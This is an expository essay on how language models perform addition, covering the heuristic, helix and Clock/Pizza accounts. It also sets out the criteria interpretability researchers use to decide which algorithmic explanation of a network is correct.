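In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters). In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to solve most arithmetic problems. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", in contrast to a single coherent algorithm. They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a heuristic of this kind. Removing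 the neurons for one heuristic usually did more damage to problems that fit it than to others.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a helix. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b that later layers turn into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure a Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Since the Pizza algorithm also leaves its answer on a circle, their evidence supports a circular code for numbers more strongly than the Clock.

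*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. The last-digit path uses features that resemble entries in an addition table, so adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes an answer ending in 5. If the rough estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

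Differences between models cannot explain all the disagreement, because the first two studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and it also responds to one point on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of period 10. The last-digit path in Claude could use the same circle, and the rough-size path could use the line and the circle of period 100. Removing neurons by rule cannot distinguish rules from circles, because removing neurons that each cover part of a circle would also mostly affect the sums in that part.

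The accounts do conflict over what happens in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model first forms a representation of a + b, which later layers read. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, although they found that some neurons pass information about a single number to later layers. One could test this by changing the helix for a + b after layer 18 while leaving the helices for a and b alone. If the later neurons follow the changed helix, their rules read the sum. If they still follow a and b, their rules are separate ways of computing the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that later neurons in GPT-J depend mostly on a + b, which favours the first possibility. The evidence was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B, and they accept that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses together.

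### Later work on addition

Later studies have not agreed on one procedure for addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic accounts and tries to connect them by following addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) still describes the mechanisms as debated. It proposes that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and that noise can make the model round it the wrong way.

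There is more agreement about how models represent numbers. In *Close enough?* (2026), Michal Štefánik and colleagues found similar wave-like codes across model families. They could also predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed these waves.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary numbers, months, days and hours, and traced it to 28 neurons. In an example from Goodfire's *A geometric calculator*, the model finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The task is addition modulo 12, but Llama first computes 14, which would be the same point as 2 on a circle of 12, so its algorithm differs from both the Clock and the Pizza.

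## What would make one algorithmic explanation the correct one?

Researchers have published several accounts of how language models add numbers, and each passed the tests its proponents chose. Choosing between them requires a standard of correctness and a check that they disagree, because two different explanations of one network can both be true.

### When two explanations conflict

Explanations at different levels of detail are often compatible. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the last nonzero remainder, 6, is the answer. The first version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, going from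 48 to 30 to 12. The second takes the remainder in a single step, without specifying how. Any program that follows the first version also follows the second, but a program that finds remainders by long division follows only the second.

One program therefore implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others. Two descriptions of a program can reasonably be said to conflict if no single, more detailed procedure could satisfy both. Repeated subtraction and long division conflict in this sense as accounts of how one program finds a remainder. The Pizza algorithm and the remainder strategy of McCracken and colleagues are compatible, since one network can follow both.

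Explanations can also differ because they answer different questions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that "why this?" always means "why this rather than that?" Suppose a network adds modulo 12 using the circles k = 1 and k = 5, and correctly gives 2 as the answer to 8 + 6. The wrong answer 3 gets a logit of 0.87 on the k = 1 circle, close to the maximum of 1, but −0.87 on the k = 5 circle. The k = 5 circle therefore explains why the network answers 2 rather than 3. For the wrong answer 7 the logits are swapped, so the k = 1 circle explains why the network answers 2 rather than 7. Two researchers who credit different circles can both be right, because they may be explaining different contrasts.

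The Clock and the Pizza conflict as accounts of how the same network handles the same circle, because the Clock multiplies coordinates and the Pizza averages them. Alice's and Bob's readings of the three-neuron XOR network also conflict. In that network, h₁ copies x, h₂ copies y, h₃ is on when both inputs are 1, and the output is true when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds ½. Alice reads this as an OR of h₁ − h₃ and h₂ − h₃, and Bob reads it as an AND of 1 − h₃ and h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

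### Outputs and interventions

Under the weakest standard, an explanation only has to reproduce the network's outputs. This rules out procedures that give wrong answers, but it can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which both add correctly, or one student's XOR formula from the other's. Comparing logits instead of answers can help distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. In Model A, the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues studied, the Pizza formula fits the logits much better than the Clock formula. But logits can also mislead, as in the networks Yip and colleagues trained, whose logits fitted the Clock formula better although their attention could not multiply.

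A stronger standard requires interventions on the algorithm and the network to have matching effects. This can distinguish a network that keeps a and b on separate circles from one that keeps only their midpoint, but it can't distinguish Alice's explanation from Bob's. A researcher can switch the three hidden neurons on or off in eight combinations, four of which never occur in normal use. If any value above ½ counts as true, Alice's OR gate and Bob's AND gate both match the network's output in all eight.

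The standard also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, almost any algorithm for the task can meet the standard, a problem Sutter and colleagues called the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Description length

One response is to charge an explanation for the complexity of its alignment map. The minimum description length principle, from statistics and information theory, does this by counting the bits needed to write everything down:

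total length = algorithm + alignment map + corrections for errors.

The best explanation is the one with the smallest total. A contrived map adds to the total of the algorithm that needs it, as do the errors of a simple algorithm that fits badly.

For Model A, the calculation clearly favours the Pizza. The network produces 59 logits for each of the 59 × 59 pairs of numbers, or 205,379 in all. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula leaves about 1 per cent of the variance in these logits unexplained, and the Clock formula about 25 per cent. Under a standard code for normally distributed errors, correcting the Clock formula therefore takes about 2.3 (½ log₂ 25) more bits per logit than correcting the Pizza formula. The total difference is more than 470,000 bits, while the extra factor in the Pizza formula takes perhaps a few dozen bits to write down.

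A standard based on description length can still admit contrived maps. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can pair a base input with a different source input in about 163 million ways. The relabelling that fits any algorithm to any network needs an entry for each pair, but a short program could generate the whole table. For each pair, it would run the algorithm to get the desired answer, then search for unused activations that make the network give that answer. To exclude such maps, the standard must also penalise running time or forbid maps that contain the algorithm they are supposed to find.

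In the XOR case, which explanation is shorter depends on the language used to write the formulas. Alice's variables have four terms and Bob's have five, counting the constant 1. In a language with a symbol for "not", Bob can write 1 − h₃ as "not h₃", so both have four terms. Changing the language alters description lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for 205,379 logits but can change which of two short formulas is shorter.

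A short description may also fail to explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original data but doesn't generally help anyone understand it. Compact proofs address part of this problem, because an explanation rates higher if it reduces the work needed to guarantee a network's accuracy.

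### What an explanation leaves out

Most explanations cover a small part of a network and imply that the rest does not matter for the behaviour in question. Swapping values inside the chosen part does not test whether the rest matters. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well different metrics detect false explanations when the right answer is known.

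Their benchmark has ten systems, including a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, a transformer compiled from a known program for ranking numbers, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Each system comes with an accepted high-level explanation, such as the ideal gas law for the gas, and an alignment map the researchers built by hand. They made invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the map. A good metric should give almost no error for the valid version and a clear error for the invalid ones.

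Of more than thirty metrics tested, those based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or the information in a system's internal states did not reliably separate valid explanations from invalid ones. Causal metrics did better, but their results varied. In six further experiments with planted errors, interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the errors. A new metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six.

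CAE is the average gap between what the explanation implies and what the system does after an intervention. It can change several variables at once and check intermediate variables, whereas interchange intervention accuracy checks only outputs. CAE also puts random values into the components that the explanation leaves out and counts any resulting change as an error. Without this step, it missed two of the six planted errors.

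The same step would reject both partial explanations of the XOR network that averages a counting half and a difference half, because randomising the half that each explanation leaves out can change the answer. It would also be a good test of the claim that Clock networks contain only a disc. Researchers could randomise the small part of the activations that the disc omits and check whether the network starts to fail on numbers that are opposite each other on the circle.

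Alice and Bob both pass. Alice's variables stay the same when all three neurons rise by the same amount, and Bob's stay the same when h₁ rises and h₂ falls by the same amount. Neither change affects h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. Both students use h₃ in two variables, so requiring each neuron to belong to only one variable, as Méloux and colleagues do in their benchmark, would disqualify them both. But that rule would also exclude genuine variables spread over shared neurons.

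Random values can push a system into states that it never enters in normal use, which can make a valid explanation look worse. In one of the six experiments, CAE detected the planted error better without random values.

About 30 interventions were enough to expose an invalid explanation in most of the systems. Rarer errors take more. If an explanation is wrong for a fraction q of interventions, a researcher needs about 3/q random interventions for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. An error that appears once in a million interventions would therefore take about three million. In experiments on ranking transformers of different sizes, the number of interventions needed also grew in proportion to the rarity of the error.

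CAE evaluates an alignment map that someone has already chosen. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map can still pass.

### Predicting damage and retraining

A correct explanation should also predict what happens when a network is altered in ways that nobody used to develop the explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend looking for patterns of breakdown that are characteristic of a particular algorithm. Two small networks for XOR illustrate how this can work. Each outputs "true" when its total exceeds ½:

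counting network = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

comparing network = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

They give identical outputs on all four inputs, but they fail differently when someone deletes a neuron.

| Deleted neuron | Errors in the counting network | Errors in the comparing network |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| First | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

No deletion makes the comparing network wrong on (1, 1), because equal inputs cancel in both of its neurons.

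The two networks also differ in what they can learn next. Suppose a researcher freezes the hidden neurons and retrains only their outgoing weights to compute OR, which is true for (1, 1) and false for (0, 0). The counting network can learn this by changing one weight from −2 to −1, but the comparing network cannot learn it because neither of its hidden neurons is on for (1, 1) or (0, 0).

Zhong and colleagues used damage in a similar way. When they deleted all but one circle, the Pizza and Clock networks showed different patterns of error.

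Alice and Bob describe the same network, so the test is whether either can predict how it behaves when altered. Suppose a researcher sets the three neurons to 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The sum is 0.8, so the network outputs "true". Alice's variables are both 0.4, which counts as false, so her OR gate wrongly predicts "false". Bob's are 1 and 0.8, so his AND gate correctly predicts "true". If the researcher instead sets the neurons to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2 and the network outputs "false". Alice predicts this correctly, but Bob's variables are both 0.6, so his AND gate wrongly predicts "true".

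Retraining the output neuron shows what each student's explanation leaves out. Bob's second variable means "at least one input is 1", so Bob would expect the network to learn OR easily. Alice's variables have the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an output neuron that received only those variables couldn't learn OR. It could learn "x but not y", which is one of her variables, but Bob's variables are not enough for that function because they have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The actual network can learn both functions, as the plain rule about h₁, h₂ and h₃ predicts, so by this standard that rule is a better explanation than either student's.

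Damaging a network can only help researchers choose among algorithms they have already thought of, and large models sometimes compensate for a deleted component, which hides its role. Some predictions also succeed without showing which algorithm a network uses. Schiffman correctly predicted how the modulus p affects the delay before a network generalises, using only the circular code that the Clock and Pizza algorithms share.

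### Agreement across training runs

Researchers might also trust an explanation more if it holds for networks trained from different seeds. This test filters out details specific to a single run, such as which frequencies a network uses or which neuron computes what. Algorithmic cores and congruity scores are two ways to look for agreement across networks.

Training can produce different algorithms, which is a problem for a rule that requires explanations to agree across trained models. GPT-2 models trained on long sequences of permutations split about evenly between two algorithms, so the rule would reject a true explanation of each model. For the Clock and the Pizza, it would keep what the two algorithms have in common and discard the steps on which they differ. Agreement can also come from the method of analysis. Sutter and colleagues, for example, used non-linear maps to align one algorithm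 with random language models of every size.

The table applies each standard to the two test cases.

| Standard | Clock or Pizza? | Alice or Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Answers do not decide; logits favour the Pizza in Model A | Undecided |
| Same effects of interventions | Can decide, if the map is simple | Undecided for on/off values |
| Shortest total description | Pizza for Model A | Depends on the language |
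| Nothing relevant left out | Can test whether a disc is enough | Both pass |
| Predicts damage and retraining | Separates them | Each fails somewhere |
| Same across training runs | Keeps only what they share | Undecided |

### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Philosophers and researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend a realist view, hold that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This "ur-explanation", as they call it, consists of internal computations over the representations the network has learned. In their terms, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and it has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer.

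Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts a defence of scientific realism that Putnam made famous, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. They apply it first to networks, whose success at prediction suggests that they have captured real structure in the world, and then to explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what it claims, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique.

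The argument supports approximate truth better than it supports uniqueness, since Alice and Bob both succeed on a wide range of interventions. Van Fraassen also offered a rival account of scientific success, in which theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that fail. This account fits alignment searches well, because they adjust the map until its predictions come true. Success on the kind of swap used to train the map is therefore unsurprising. Correct predictions about damage, retraining or unfamiliar inputs are harder to explain this way, so they are better evidence for realism.

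Judging explanatory faithfulness also requires a measure of how closely two sets of values match, and usually a map between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on a researcher's concepts and goals. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. They also note that a complete record of a network's arithmetic is always available as an explanation but rarely a good one. Their realism therefore needs a second standard, such as brevity, to choose among faithful explanations.

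They suggest the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues as an example of explanatory faithfulness. They also require a mechanistic explanation to have no gaps between cause and effect, but this account treated the MLP as a black box. It is therefore better evidence that researchers can approach the realist's goal than that they have reached it.

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict and control a network. Van Fraassen held a related view of science, in which a theory must be right about observable things, and belief in the rest is optional. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can observe every activation in a network, although they cannot directly observe whether a pattern of activations is, for example, a variable for carrying the one.

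Sutter and colleagues found such a pattern in Llama and could use it to reliably control the model's answers, even though the model apparently did not use it to add. A pragmatist who only wants to edit answers could accept the carry variable, but one who also wants to predict the effect of removing the pattern could not, because removing it barely affected the model's accuracy. As pragmatists require more kinds of prediction, their standard differs less from the realist's in practice.

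Williams and colleagues defend pluralism and reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. On this view, the remainder strategy and the disc can both be good descriptions of one network, because they support different predictions. Pluralism helps less when two explanations compete on the same level and for the same purpose. It also does not make every explanation acceptable, since researchers with different goals can still agree that a prediction failed.

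### Differences that no experiment can settle

In some cases the choice between two descriptions may stay open permanently. Physicists have two standard formulations of classical mechanics. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness s, the Lagrangian formulation uses position x and velocity, and yields one equation for the acceleration:

m·x″ = −s·x.

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum u, and yields two equations for how they change:

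x′ = u/m, u′ = −s·x.

Substituting u = m·x′ turns the pair into the single equation, so the two formulations predict the same motion. Philosophers still dispute whether the formulations describe the same underlying structure. Jill North argued in 2009 that Hamiltonian mechanics is the better guide to that structure because it assumes less, and others have disagreed.

Some differences between explanations of networks are of this kind. "The network adds the two points" and "the network finds their midpoint" differ by a factor of 2, which the next layer's weights can absorb. No experiment could favour one over the other, and by Shapiro's test they describe a single realization. Alice's and Bob's readings cannot be translated into each other, because each preserves a distinction between inputs that the other loses. Clock and Pizza cannot be translated into each other either, because the midpoint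 of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle does not determine their sum.

### Networks without a short algorithm

All this assumes a network has an algorithm worth finding. Seiller argues that an algorithm should be a short description that people can understand and communicate, unlike the full list of a network's matrices.

Seiller defines succinctness using a function f that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size f(n) or less. Seiller then states that the share of programs with succinct algorithms approaches zero as programs get larger, because there are too few short descriptions. With f(n) = √n, a succinct algorithm for a 100-bit program has at most ten bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, or about 10³⁰, but only 2,047 descriptions of up to ten bits. If each description yields one program, almost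 no 100-bit program has a succinct algorithm.

However, one algorithm can have many implementations, like the hand-coded transformers of Sun and Toneva, so a very large number of programs can implement the same short algorithm. The counting argument shows that most programs cannot be reconstructed from a short description, but does not show that most implement no short algorithm. Trained networks are also not a random sample of programs, because training selects weights that fit regularities in the data.

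A particular network may not have a succinct algorithm. A network trained on random labels can only memorise them, and no procedure much shorter than the list of labels could reproduce them. Arithmetic in language models may be an intermediate case. If Nikankin and colleagues are right that it relies on a large collection of simple rules, the correct explanation could be shorter than the weights but much longer than the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

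### The difficulty of finding the best circuit

Even when a good explanation exists, researchers may have no practical way to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many of the circuit-finding problems they studied for MLPs are NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the MLP's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

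One such problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on a given input. A researcher can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but the number of candidates is enormous. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking one candidate may require a search over inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere.

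The difficulty remains even for shallow networks. Under the same assumption about P and NP, no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Counting all the qualifying circuits is also intractable in general, so researchers can't expect to repeat the exhaustive XOR counts on large networks.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate the problem for known inputs into a standard logic problem, for which good practical solvers exist.

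They show that a more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is achievable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but may also contain many useless ones. To see why it is easy to find, suppose that a network of 1,000 neurons gives the right answer and an empty network does not. If a researcher removes the neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing one more must break the behaviour. The researcher can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range to search. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal. A different order of removal can lead to a different circuit, and the search does not show how many others would have worked.
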